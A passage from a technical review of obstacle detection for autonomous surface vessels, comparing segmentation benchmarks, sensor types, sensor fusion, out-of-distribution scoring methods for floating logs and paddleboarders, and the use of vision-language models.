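WaSR scored an F1 of 93.5 on MODS but 61.6 on LaRS, even though it was trained on LaRS images for the LaRS test. MODS contains only sea scenes, while LaRS also includes rivers, lakes and canals, and its scenes are deliberately harder.

The LaRS test also overturned the assumption that maritime networks need a maritime design:

| Network | Precision | Recall | F1 | mIoU | Frames per second |
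|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNet (general) | 67.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 | 97.2 | 4.2 |
| SegFormer (general) | 63.8 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 96.8 | 5.6 |
| STDC2 (general, fast) | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 94.5 | 56.5 |
| WaSR-T (maritime) | 59.7 | 64.7 | 62.1 | 96.7 | 11.1 |
| WaSR (maritime) | 59.9 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 96.6 | 16.5 |

Extra computing doesn't fully explain the general networks' lead. KNet needs about five times as many arithmetic operations per image as WaSR, but SegFormer needs only about a third as many. KNet and SegFormer both use newer designs that combine information from distant parts of the image, which may help to distinguish a small obstacle from a wave. The networks differed most on small obstacles. KNet's 73.4 was the best score of 2023, but the benchmark's server still accepts entries, so it may not be the best today.

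Small vessels can't carry the workstation hardware used for these tests. Teršek, Žust and Kristan (2023) replaced the most demanding stages of WaSR with lighter ones. The new network, eWaSR, had an F1 score only 0.52 per cent lower and ran at 115 frames a second on a standard graphics processor, compared with 11 for the original. On an OAK-D, a small camera with a built-in processor, WaSR didn't fit into memory and eWaSR ran at 5.5 frames a second. At that rate, a vessel doing 20 knots moves about two metres between frames.

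Embedded networks have since improved further. According to the 2026 workshop report by Kiefer and colleagues, the winner of the 2025 embedded contest scored an F1 of 67.1 on LaRS at 85 frames a second, on a newer device from the same maker. That is higher than WaSR's score on a workstation. The 2026 winner scored slightly lower, at 66.0, but was better at finding the smallest obstacles.

Average scores hide large differences between scenes. Žust and colleagues examined the results of several networks by scene. All of these networks handled moderate reflections fairly well, but their F1 scores dropped sharply with strong ones, and rivers were harder than open water. Among the special conditions, the networks did best with sun glitter, fog and wakes, while scenes with plants or debris were among the worst.

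The label for plants and debris describes the whole scene, so the result doesn't show that the networks missed the debris itself. It does point to a problem with treating everything that isn't water as an obstacle. A perfect water detector would report lily pads, foam and floating leaves, and a vessel that stops for every mat of weed is useless on many rivers. To pass through weed but avoid a log, the software needs to tell them apart, which requires some of the naming that this approach was supposed to avoid.

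### What still passes for water

Objects level with the surface are difficult for reasons of geometry as well as colour. A camera near the water views a flat object almost edge-on. If the camera is h metres above the surface, a flat object of length L that points towards it from distance D spans about

$$\frac{f\,h\,L}{D^2}$$

pixels from top to bottom, where f is the focal length in pixels. With the 1,920-pixel focal length used in the earlier collision examples and a camera two metres up, a 3.2-metre board at 100 metres spans 1.2 pixels. Raising the camera to six metres gives 3.7. A taller mast is one of the cheapest ways to make low debris visible, although small boats can't carry much height.

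A paddler can be visible when her board is not. In *Hallucinating Hidden Obstacles for Unmanned Surface Vehicles Using a Compositional Model*, Muhovič, Koporec and Perš (2023) filmed people in boats, kayaks and canoes and on paddleboards with a camera 1 to 1.5 metres above the water. They ran YOLOv7, a general detector, on the video, and in 3 to 5 per cent of cases it detected a person but no craft under them.

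People can't stand or sit on water, so one method infers a craft whenever the detector finds a person alone. The software learns from images where the detector found both person and craft. It records where the corners of the craft usually lie in relation to the person, scaled to the person's apparent size, and uses this to draw in a missing craft. On the lake recordings used for training, the estimated and detected widths overlapped by about 60 per cent, and the overlap was lower elsewhere. The method did badly on an unusually long canoe. It could be tested only where the detector had found the craft, so its accuracy on craft the detector misses is still unmeasured. Even so, widening the obstacle around a standing figure only slightly reduces the vessel's room to manoeuvre.

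Even with extra frames, WaSR-T still makes mistakes, including on thin objects, small objects within the reflection of something larger, and reflections on completely still water, which don't move and so provide no clue over time.

Shallow water probably causes both false alarms and missed obstacles. In clear water, a camera can record pale sand, dark weed and rocks on the bottom, and a network may report some of these as obstacles. A network trained to ignore the bottom may also miss a rock just below the surface. The label "water" describes only how the surface looks, so the vessel still needs charts and an echo sounder to determine whether the water is deep enough for its hull.

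### Depth from two cameras, and motion from one

Stereo vision estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift (the disparity) is larger for nearer objects. For an object at distance D, the disparity is fB/D, where f is the cameras' focal length and B is the separation between them. Software can then look for anything that rises above the plane of the water, whatever it is.

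How clearly an object stands out depends on its height. Just above the top of an object of height H, the camera records water farther away. The difference in disparity between the two is

$$\Delta d=\frac{fB}{D}\cdot\frac{H}{h}$$

Stereo cameras judge distance from disparity, the shift in an object's position between the two images. With cameras 30 centimetres apart and two metres above the water, the disparity of a standing paddler 1.7 metres tall at 50 metres differs from that of the water behind by 9.8 pixels. For a log showing 20 centimetres above the surface at the same distance, the difference is 1.2 pixels, the same as for a 20-centimetre wave. Stereo should therefore pick out the paddler, but it can't distinguish the log from the sea around it by height alone.

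Moving stereo cameras farther apart increases the signal, but Bovcon and Kristan point out that small USVs need narrow rigs to stay stable. Stereo also needs visible texture to match between the images, so it fails on calm, featureless water.

Motion offers another cue that needs no name. A long-established method for fixed cameras, background subtraction, models the normal scene and flags whatever changes. On a moving boat surrounded by waves, nearly everything changes. The growth of an object's image is more useful. If its apparent size grows from s₁ to s₂ over a time T while the vessel closes at constant speed, the time left before impact is

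$$t=\frac{T}{s_2/s_1-1}$$

A shape that grows from 16 to 17.6 pixels in two seconds is 20 seconds away. This holds for a paddler, a boat or a container, because the object's real size cancels out of the calculation. The method avoids the distance error that misclassifying the object can cause, but it needs precise measurements. If the second size is wrong by one pixel, the estimate could fall anywhere from 12 to 53 seconds.

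### Lidar and radar

Muhovič and Perš (2025) note in *MULTIAQUA* that lidar does not detect the water surface, since little of the laser light returns to the sensor. Any group of returns from open water is therefore probably an object. However, Liu and colleagues list reflections from the water surface among lidar's sources of interference, so this rule has exceptions.

Jeong (2024), in *Robust Perception and Navigation of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Challenging Environments*, summarises a method that uses this kind of evidence to find obstacles not known in advance. The software converts the three-dimensional points into a flat image centred on the sensor. It searches outwards from each point for neighbours that belong with it, then merges the groups into objects. These overlapped with the true objects by 84.5 per cent on average, compared with 19 to 26 per cent for the other methods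 tested. Processing each scan took about 36 milliseconds. The other methods probably did badly because returns at sea are sparser and less steady than on roads, where methods for self-driving cars work.

The 84.5 per cent figure measures how well the software groups the points that the lidar records, so it excludes objects that the lidar misses, such as a log that returns no points. If a 16-beam lidar has beams two degrees apart vertically, a log showing 20 centimetres above the water can lie between two beams at any distance beyond 6 metres, and a standing paddler can do so beyond 49 metres. Some scans will still hit the log because the boat's pitching moves the beams up and down. Lidars with finer spacing do better but cost more.

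Radar reaches much farther but shows less detail. Liu and colleagues give the range resolution of X-band marine radar as 1 to 15 metres and that of S-band as 10 to 30 metres. Newer millimetre-wave radar, developed for cars, resolves 0.1 to 2 metres and also measures an object's height and its speed towards or away from the sensor, but it works only at short range. Speed may help to distinguish a moving boat from the waves, but it is less useful for detecting a log, which drifts with the water around it.

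### Thermal images

The 2026 MaCVi workshop included a contest for detecting objects in thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. The contest had only two classes, "vessel" and "navigational object", and 704 training images. Most of the labelled objects were very small, and the median navigational object was about 8 by 19 pixels.

The winning entry had an average precision of 0.487 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.314 for the organisers' baseline. It combined six detectors and took two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor, long enough for a vessel doing 20 knots to travel more than a kilometre. The baseline processed about 32 images a second. Every method found vessels more easily than navigational objects.

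In the third-placed entry, correcting inconsistent wind turbine labels gave a larger gain than any other single technique reported in the contest. A horizon detector also helped by removing "navigational objects" that appeared in the sky.

The contest had no class for paddlers or logs, so none of this measures how well thermal cameras detect them. Muhovič and Perš point out that thermal contrast comes from differences in how materials emit heat as well as from differences in temperature. A log as cold as the sea might therefore still stand out a little, at least where it isn't covered by a film of water.

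### What each sensor is likely to register

There appear to be no published measurements of the distance at which each sensor detects a paddleboarder, a log or a half-sunk container. Liu and colleagues' comparison rates detection range only as short, medium or long, without saying what is being detected. The following expectations come from the physics of each sensor and from the calculations above:

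| Object | Camera | Lidar | Marine radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing paddleboarder | Good by day, though the board may disappear | Good at close range | Weak echo, easily lost among waves | Body likely, board unlikely |
| Wet log, mostly under water | Short range and intermittent | A few returns at close range | Unlikely | Little contrast |
| Steel container awash | Exposed edges, intermittent | Exposed edges at close range | Possible, but waves hide it | Little contrast unless the sun has warmed it |
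| Fully submerged object | Only in clear, shallow water | Very unlikely | No | No |

Material alone doesn't determine whether radar can detect an object. The steel of a shipping container reflects radar strongly, but a flat side can send the echo away from the vessel, and a container awash has little above the surface to reflect anything. To detect an object entirely under water, the vessel needs forward-looking sonar, which uses sound instead of light or radio waves.

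### How fusion can lose the log

Combining sensors works well when they fail for different reasons. Glare affects cameras but not radar, for example, and radar clutter doesn't affect cameras. But the benefit depends on how the software treats an object that only one sensor detects.

Suppose a camera detects 90 per cent of ships and 70 per cent of logs within some distance, while the radar detects 95 per cent of ships but only 5 per cent of logs. If the sensors fail independently and the software requires both to agree, it reports 86 per cent of ships and 3.5 per cent of logs. This rule lets through few false alarms, so it would appear to work very well in a test with ships. If either sensor is enough, the software reports more than 99 per cent of ships and about 72 per cent of logs, but it also reports both sensors' false alarms.

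More careful systems weigh the evidence from each sensor, but they can still go wrong if they assume the wrong detection rate. Suppose one suspicious patch in 100 is a real obstacle, and each sensor gives a false alarm at 1 per cent of empty patches. A camera detection then raises the probability of an obstacle from 1 to 41 per cent. If the radar reports nothing and the software assumes that radar detects 90 per cent of obstacles, a figure measured on boats, the probability falls to 7 per cent and the planner may ignore the patch. The correct figure for logs, 5 per cent, would leave the probability at 40 per cent.

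The software therefore needs a different detection rate for each kind of object, but it hasn't yet identified the object. The safe choice is to give a missing radar echo almost no weight when the camera detects something small and low. A missing echo can still count as evidence that the object isn't a large ship, which the radar should detect.

Networks that learn to combine sensors can develop a similar fault. Muhovič and Perš built MULTIAQUA from synchronised colour, thermal, lidar and other data, and the 2026 workshop used it for a contest with daytime and night-time tests. For floating obstacles, the overlap between the areas the winner predicted and the true areas fell from 78.8 per cent by day to 35.4 per cent at night. The runner-up's overlap fell from 70.3 to 7.4 per cent, even though thermal images don't depend on daylight. Training in daylight does little to make a network rely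 on its thermal input, because the colour image is nearly always clearer. The dataset has only one night sequence, from a river in Slovenia, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

Disagreement between sensors can be a warning. *When appearance and motion disagree* describes a check for shore defences that raises an alarm when radar tracks an object that the camera does not detect. A vessel could apply this check to either sensor, keeping any object that one detects repeatedly and the other misses, then slowing down or pointing a camera with a narrower field of view at it. This would produce more false alarms than requiring both sensors to detect the object. Developers could measure how many more false alarms it would produce, and how many more logs the vessel would detect, by towing a log past the vessel and recording what each stage of the software discards.

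## Scoring how unfamiliar an object is

A monitoring program can help catch confident wrong labels, such as "boat" for a log, by giving each detection an unfamiliarity score. The score should be higher for objects unlike the training data. When it passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm, and the vessel can stop relying on the label.

Maritime researchers also use the term "out-of-distribution detection" for a different task. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) uses it to mean predicting when the vessel's own state will become abnormal as it follows a path, so its results don't apply to objects in view.

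### Scoring a detection

The simplest monitor scores unfamiliarity as one minus the top softmax probability. Bendale and Boult found that most unfamiliar objects still get a high top probability, so this monitor misses many of them.

Energy uses the raw scores z₁ to z_N that go into softmax:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{z_k}$$

A strongly negative energy means that at least one class has a high raw score. Suppose a network with three classes gives one object the raw scores 3, 1 and 0.5, and another 10, 8 and 7.5. The second object's scores are each 7 higher, so softmax gives both objects a top probability of 82 per cent. Their energies are about −3.2 and −10.2. If ordinary boats usually have energies near −10, a monitor can use energy to flag the first object, even though both objects have the same softmax probabilities.

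Energy helps only if unfamiliar objects get lower raw scores than familiar ones. They often do, because training raises the score of the correct class for familiar objects. But training doesn't directly control the scores of unfamiliar objects, so a log shaped like a hull could still score 10 for "boat".

Another approach measures distance in feature space. It uses the features f(x) from which the network computes its raw scores. The monitor stores the average features μ_c of each known class and measures how far a new object lies from the nearest average:

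$$D(x)=\min_c\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary, so a given difference counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. With a single feature, suppose boats average 10 and buoys 2, both with a standard deviation of 2. An object at 18 is four standard deviations from the boats and eight from the buoys, so its score is 4. The weakness is that training rewards only the features that separate known classes. If none of them distinguishes wood from fibreglass, a log can land among the boats. (The alert in Christensen and colleagues' Semantic Lookout also compares new inputs with stored ones, but uses written descriptions of whole scenes.)

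A monitor can also run the network several times on the same image, switching off a random selection of its internal units each time. This is Monte Carlo dropout. If the answers vary from run to run, the training data probably didn't settle what the object is. One measure of the disagreement is mutual information:

$$MI=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Here p_t is the set of class probabilities from run t, p̄ is their average over T runs, and the entropy H is highest when the probability is spread evenly.

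If every run gives a distant speck 50 per cent for boat and 50 per cent for buoy, the mutual information is zero, because all the runs give the same probabilities. If half the runs give 99 per cent for boat and the other half give 99 per cent for buoy, the average is still 50–50 but the mutual information is 0.64. The method can therefore separate some ambiguous images, where the runs match, from unfamiliar ones, where they differ. It fails when every run gives the same wrong answer. Ten runs also take roughly ten times as much computing as one.

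### Training on sample outliers

Developers can also train a network on objects outside its class list, a technique called outlier exposure. For road scenes, they often cut objects out of general photographs, paste them into street images and train the network to assign low confidence to the pasted objects. Shoeb and colleagues warn that the network may learn to recognise those particular objects instead of unfamiliar objects in general. In their tests, this training also lowered accuracy on the known classes by about two percentage points.

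Virtual outlier synthesis needs no outside images. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each known class and draws points from the thin outer parts of that distribution. The network then learns to give these points a different energy from real examples, while still learning to classify the real ones. The total training penalty is

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\beta L_{\text{outlier}}$$

where β sets how much weight the second task gets. The artificial outliers all lie close to a known class, so they may be better practice for an odd-looking boat than for a log.

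### The SHIPS study

*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) combines virtual outliers, energy and dropout for the GreenHopper, a ferry intended to cross the Limfjord autonomously at Aalborg, Denmark. The group's earlier detector could only tell ships from buoys. The new network takes an image of a single object and assigns it to a more specific class.

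They built a dataset called SHIPS from their own recordings, the Singapore Maritime Dataset, online pictures of the Limfjord and several general image collections. It has about 14,000 images in seven classes: red buoy, green buoy, commercial vessel, leisure craft, sailboat with its sail up, sailboat with its sail down, and "Human / Kayak". The last class has 941 images, or 6.7 per cent of the total. A paddleboarder would probably resemble some of the examples in that class, so she might not be unfamiliar to this network.

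Becktor and colleagues took their unfamiliar images from six general datasets commonly used for this purpose, none of them maritime. The images showed surface textures, house numbers, and indoor and outdoor scenes. A log in grey water looks far more like a boat than a house number does, so the results probably overstate how well the method would identify debris as unfamiliar.

They report a 44.2 per cent improvement in FPR95 over an ordinary network, but researchers use that name for two different measures. For a vessel, the more useful one is the share of familiar objects wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. The 44.2 per cent refers instead to the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones. The paper gives both:

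| Network | Unfamiliar images accepted (%) | Familiar objects flagged (%) | Accuracy on known classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 54.66 | 48.62 | 97.58 |
| With virtual outliers | 32.26 | 44.17 | 97.58 |
| With virtual outliers and ten dropout runs | 30.64 | 39.41 | 97.32 |
| The same, with logit normalisation | 76.27 | 62.50 | 96.68 |

The share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 54.66 to 30.64 per cent, a relative drop of 43.9 per cent by the table's figures. The share of familiar objects flagged fell by only 19 per cent, to 39.41 per cent. A ferry using this monitor at that threshold would flag about two in five of the ordinary boats and buoys it met.

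Logit normalisation, in the last row, divides the raw scores by their overall size during training, so that the network can't lower its penalty just by making all its scores larger. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small everyday photographs, adding it gave the study's best results and cut the share of familiar images flagged to 12 per cent. On SHIPS, the monitor performed worse with it than with the ordinary network, though accuracy on the known classes stayed above 96 per cent. Becktor and colleagues suspect that the small, unbalanced dataset caused this. A developer can't safely choose a monitor by its results on everyday photographs, or judge it by the accuracy of the network it monitors.

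According to the paper's table, dropout disagreement was about 4.5 times as high for unfamiliar images as for familiar ones, and about seven times as high for familiar objects that the network named wrongly as for those it named correctly. The table contradicts a statement in the paper's text that disagreement was lower for unfamiliar images. If the table is right, disagreement may warn of a wrong name at least as well as it warns of an unfamiliar object.

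### Leaving a class out of training

A more realistic test is to remove a known class from the training data and check whether the monitor flags it. The labels already exist, so this takes little extra work. The developer has to remove the images that contain the class as well as the labels, or the detector will learn to treat the class as background.

Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, applied out-of-distribution methods to synthetic overhead images to examine how a vessel classifier handles rare types of ship outside its class list. They noted that there was little earlier maritime work of this kind. An overhead image shows a ship's full outline, which no wave crest can hide, so success on such images would be only weak evidence of how the methods would perform with a camera two metres above the water.

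The classes in overhead datasets are also very similar to one another. *Ship classification from overhead imagery* (2019), for instance, uses barges, cargo ships, container ships and tankers. A monitor tested on a held-out tanker would have to distinguish it from three other kinds of large ship. *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data* (Warner and Patel, 2024) tested a broader distinction, between ships and clutter in satellite images. Two classifiers built to recognise unknown inputs did better than OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method.

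The software company Kitware ran a held-out test on images taken across the water. Funk, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Novel Objects and Anomalies in Marine Imagery using VIAME*, trained a detector on eight classes from the Singapore Maritime Dataset and left out buoys. Their monitor measures how far a new object's features lie from stored examples of each class. It uses distances between examples of different classes to estimate how far from a class an object can lie and still belong to it. If P_c is the estimated probability that the object belongs to class c, the unfamiliarity score is

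$$1-\max_c P_c$$

Lynch, Brockman and colleagues (2024) report in *Creating Deep Learning Detectors in VIAME for Rare Objects in Marine Imagery* that the detector labelled a buoy as a vessel, but the monitor gave it a high unfamiliarity score. They describe the monitor as robust to fog, new viewpoints and new lighting. Funk and colleagues, however, show an image in which most objects got high scores even though they belonged to known classes. Both presentations give only example pictures for the maritime test, so they don't show how often either result occurs.

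They do give figures for satellite images, with 42 known classes and 18 held out. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a random unfamiliar object scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The area was 77 per cent for the distance-based monitor and 65 per cent for the softmax score. Neither monitor flagged more than 42 per cent of the held-out container ships or 12 per cent of the oil tankers, probably because both types looked too much like the known ships.

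Helicopters and railway tank cars scored zero for a different reason. The detector never outlined any of them, which Funk and colleagues attribute to how different they are from the known classes.

A held-out ship is therefore easy to detect but hard to recognise as new. A log often goes undetected, but if the detector does outline it, it is probably easy to recognise as new because it looks little like a known ship. A paddleboarder falls somewhere between the two. LaRS has up to 185 paddleboards outside its private test set, enough for a first held-out test. It has no separate class for logs, so someone would have to find them among the objects labelled "other" before holding them out.

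### Objects that never reach the monitor

A monitor that scores detections can't flag an object the detector missed. If a detector outlines 30 per cent of logs and the monitor flags 95 per cent of those, the two together flag

$$0.30\times0.95=28.5\%$$

of the logs. A perfect monitor would raise this to only 30 per cent.

A monitor's published overall score can leave out unfamiliar objects that the detector never outlined. Funk and colleagues, for example, count a miss only when the detector outlines an unfamiliar object and the monitor accepts it as known. A developer who tests a monitor on floating logs should count every log that passed the camera, including those the detector never outlined.

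### Scoring every pixel

Researchers working on self-driving cars avoid this dependence on detections by scoring every pixel. Noguchi and colleagues use a network that gives each known class k an independent probability p_k at each pixel. The first version of their score multiplies together the probabilities that the pixel does not belong to each class:

$$S=\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k)$$

This flags anything unusual, including odd patches of background. They therefore train the same network to recognise "object" as an extra class that covers cars, traffic signals and other known objects. If p_o is the probability of "object", the improved score is

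$$S=p_o\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-p_k)$$

Suppose a network gives a pixel on a log 0.2 for water, 0.1 for boat, 0.05 for buoy and 0.01 for sky. The first score is 0.68. A glitter pixel with 0.3 for water, 0.05 for boat, 0.05 for buoy and 0.1 for sky scores 0.57, so the two are hard to separate. If the log has an objectness of 0.7 and the glitter 0.1, the improved scores are 0.47 and 0.06.

On LostAndFound, a set of road images with small obstacles, objectness reduced the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged from 29.5 to 3.9 per cent, with the threshold set to detect 95 per cent of obstacle pixels. The share fell to 1.2 per cent when Noguchi and colleagues added sample outliers labelled only "object". A maritime developer could likewise add a few pictures of logs without creating a class for them. But the method depends on objectness carrying over from known objects to new ones, which may not happen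 with a low, wet log that has little in common with a boat.

Other methods use the outlines that Mask2Former proposes. One, RbA, gives a pixel a high score when no outline convincingly assigns it to a known class. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how common each patch's features are among ordinary street scenes, then uses SAM3, a general segmentation model, to average the scores over whole objects.

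The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, a road benchmark, has 388 obstacle instances. Results from the survey by Shoeb and colleagues and from *SAFe* show how much these methods have improved:

| Method | Trained on sample outliers | Average precision (%) | Ordinary pixels flagged at 95% detection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several separately trained networks | No | 1.1 | 77.2 |
| Dropout disagreement | No | 4.9 | 50.3 |
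| Top softmax probability | No | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| RbA | No | 87.9 | 3.3 |
| RbA | Yes | 95.1 | 0.08 |
| SAFe | No | 95.5 | 0.04 |

Dropout does badly here, although it helped on SHIPS. Noguchi and colleagues note that in complex street scenes, the pixels with high uncertainty often lie outside the unfamiliar objects.

Sample outliers are the likely reason for the difference between the two RbA results. Artificial outliers can mislead a network too, and Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to account for this. They train a small classifier to separate ordinary pixels from pasted-in objects, and the classifier reports how much evidence it has for each answer. With evidence e₁ for "unfamiliar" and e₀ for "familiar", its probability and its uncertainty are

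$$P(\text{unfamiliar})=\frac{e_1+1}{e_0+e_1+2},\qquad \nu=\frac{2}{e_0+e_1+2}$$

With 50 units of evidence for each answer, the probability of each is 50 per cent and the uncertainty is 0.02. With only 0.1 units for each, the probability is still 50 per cent, but the uncertainty rises to 0.91 because there is so little evidence. Training with this measure makes the classifier less confident about features that were rare in its training data. On average across five road benchmarks, the method wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of ordinary pixels when set to detect 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

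Hölle and colleagues designed their method partly because earlier methods often flagged rare known classes, such as bicycles, as unfamiliar. At sea, the equivalent mistake would be to flag a paddleboarder the network had classified correctly. This would be a false alarm, but it might also make the vessel more careful around her.

### Pixels and whole objects

As with mIoU, good pixel scores don't guarantee that a system finds each object, because large objects dominate the results. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled three road datasets to test whether methods could find and outline individual unfamiliar objects. The best of three methods had an average precision of 25 per cent. When scored on drawing rectangles around objects, the same methods missed most of them.

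The best method's average precision was 8.5 per cent for objects smaller than 1,000 pixels and 34 per cent for objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels. With the 90-degree camera from the earlier collision examples, a paddler and her board with a visible area of 0.8 square metres would cover at least 1,000 pixels only within about 54 metres of the camera. A vessel at 20 knots travels that distance in just over five seconds.

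*SAFe* improved average precision from 27 to 42 per cent on RoadObstacle21, one of the three datasets. However, it takes 7.7 seconds to process an image on a workstation graphics card, and a vessel at 20 knots travels 79 metres in that time.

Results also vary widely between benchmarks. *SAFe* flagged 0.04 per cent of ordinary pixels on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track but 23.4 per cent on PANIC, another road benchmark. SegmentMeIfYouCan scores only the road surface and discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. With the same camera, a swimmer's head with a visible area of 0.05 square metres would fall below 50 pixels beyond about 61 metres.

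### What the sea is likely to do to pixel scores

There seem to be no published trials of these pixel-level scores on vessels. Delić and colleagues list uses beyond road driving as future work.

Water will probably cause more false alarms than tarmac, because a road surface looks much the same from one frame to the next. *Quality-Driven and Diversity-Aware Sample Expansion for Robust Marine Obstacle Segmentation* (Zhang, Armin and colleagues, 2025) names sun glitter, fog and rapidly changing waves as the main difficulties at sea. A wake or a breaking crest may look unfamiliar just because it is rare in the training images. Even at the 0.04 per cent rate, 400 pixels would be flagged in an image with a million water pixels, enough for eight false patches of 50 pixels each.

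The horizon is another likely source of false alarms. Noguchi and colleagues found that their network tended to raise false alarms along the boundaries between classes, and they had to give those pixels extra weight in training. Liu and colleagues describe false alarms near the horizon as a remaining problem for maritime segmentation. A filter that removed these alarms would also remove some early warnings of distant obstacles.

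Training the network on more examples of glitter, foam and wakes should reduce the false alarms. But it would also make the network accept a wider range of appearances as water, which might include a dark, wet log.

*SAFe*'s method of removing false alarms could have the same effect. The software uses SAM3 to outline familiar background, with prompts such as "road" and "sky", and gives those areas the lowest score in the image. Delić and colleagues say that other settings would need different prompts. "Water" is an obvious choice, but if SAM3 included a half-sunk log in its outline of the water, the software would erase the log's score. Their tests on one set of small road obstacles provide some evidence for this concern. Grouping pixels into objects and suppressing the background raised average precision from 60 to 81 per cent, but the share of ordinary pixels flagged at 95 per cent detection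 also rose, from 2.5 to 11 per cent. A few obstacles probably ended up with very low scores, so the threshold had to drop much further to catch them.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms if unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose 1 object in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of those but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is right:

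$$P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.95\times0.001}{0.95\times0.001+0.05\times0.999}\approx0.019$$

Among 100,000 objects, the monitor correctly flags 95 unfamiliar ones and wrongly flags 4,995 familiar ones, so about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. At the 39.41 per cent false-flag rate from the SHIPS study, about 1 alarm in 400 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 familiar object in 1,000.

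One remedy is to require the score to stay high over several frames. If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring three flags in a row would cut the false-flag rate from 5 per cent to 0.0125 per cent. The monitor would still detect 86 per cent of unfamiliar objects, and 87 per cent of its alarms would be for unfamiliar objects.

Errors are rarely that independent, because an unusual ferry looks unusual in every frame. Suppose 1 per cent of familiar objects always get a high score, and random errors account for the rest of the 5 per cent. If the system requires three flags in a row, only about 8 per cent of its alarms are then correct. This rule filters out passing glitter well but hardly helps with familiar objects that look odd. Like a tracker's confirmation rule, it also delays warnings and can reject floating logs that appear only intermittently.

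Another remedy is to raise alarms only for objects near the planned route. A vessel that meets 200 objects a day would get about ten false alarms from the original monitor. If 1 object in 20 lies near the route, this filter reduces that to one every two days, which an operator can reasonably check. The share of correct alarms stays at 2 per cent, though, because the filter removes real and false alarms in the same proportion.

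The share improves if false alarms are more common away from the route. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a spatial filter based on the road. On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, the method's average precision was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of Maskomaly, a similar method. At 95 per cent detection, its false-alarm rate on ordinary pixels was 2.4 percentage points lower. On the water, such a filter would remove false alarms on piers and in the sky, but not those caused by glitter directly ahead.

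The filter must also allow for movement. A paddler travelling at 3 knots covers 93 metres in a minute, so for objects a minute ahead, the monitored strip must extend at least that far on either side of the route.

All these figures depend on the developer knowing which threshold catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar objects. Shoeb and colleagues point out that developers seldom have enough labelled examples to set it reliably. Familiar objects are plentiful, so developers can choose a threshold that produces a tolerable number of false alarms, but they still won't know what share of logs it catches. Even if the monitor flags 19 of 20 logs in a test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75 to nearly 100 per cent.

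## Using vision-language models to interpret unfamiliar scenes

A vision-language model (VLM) can describe a scene and answer questions about it, so it might identify a floating log and suggest how the vessel should respond. An unfamiliarity score can only show that the log is unlike the training data. Developers train VLMs on images and text from the internet, where captioned photographs of paddleboards, driftwood and diver-down flags are far more common than in maritime datasets.

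### What training on captions adds

CLIP, an early and widely used model of images and text, learned from 400 million image–text pairs, according to *Domain-Robust Marine Plastic Detection Using Vision Models* (2025). It turns an image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and does the same with a piece of text. Training adjusts the model until each photograph's embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of its own caption, and away from those of other captions. To classify a new image, software compares its embedding e with the embedding t_k of each candidate name, using the cosine similarity

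$$s_k=\frac{e\cdot t_k}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The name with the highest similarity wins. A developer can therefore add a class by typing "person on a paddleboard", without labelling a single image.

Open-vocabulary detectors apply the same idea to parts of an image and outline whatever matches a text prompt. One such detector, Grounding DINO, did badly on maritime images until Guo and colleagues trained it on some. VLMs such as GPT-4o and Gemini instead write their answer word by word, so they can mention an upturned kayak even if the prompt doesn't mention kayaks.

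Pretraining on large image collections can help even without text. Kiefer and colleagues suggest that it helped the winner of the 2026 LaRS panoptic challenge in difficult conditions.

### A list of prompts is still a list

An open-vocabulary detector looks only for objects named in its prompts, even if it could recognise others. Suppose the prompts are "boat", "buoy" and "swimmer", and an image of a log has similarities of 0.22, 0.20 and 0.19 to them. CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so "boat" gets a probability of 84 per cent. If the prompt "floating log" is added and has a similarity of 0.29, "floating log" gets 99.9 per cent.

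Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes. They ran each detector on each photograph twice, first with all 80 names as prompts and then with only the names of objects not in the picture, so every detection in the second run was an error. The detectors produced between 20 and 300 such errors per photograph on average, many of them presumably with low confidence. But confidence didn't separate the errors well from correct detections. With the confidence threshold set to keep 95 per cent of the correct detections from the first run, at best about one in five of the detections above it was correct.

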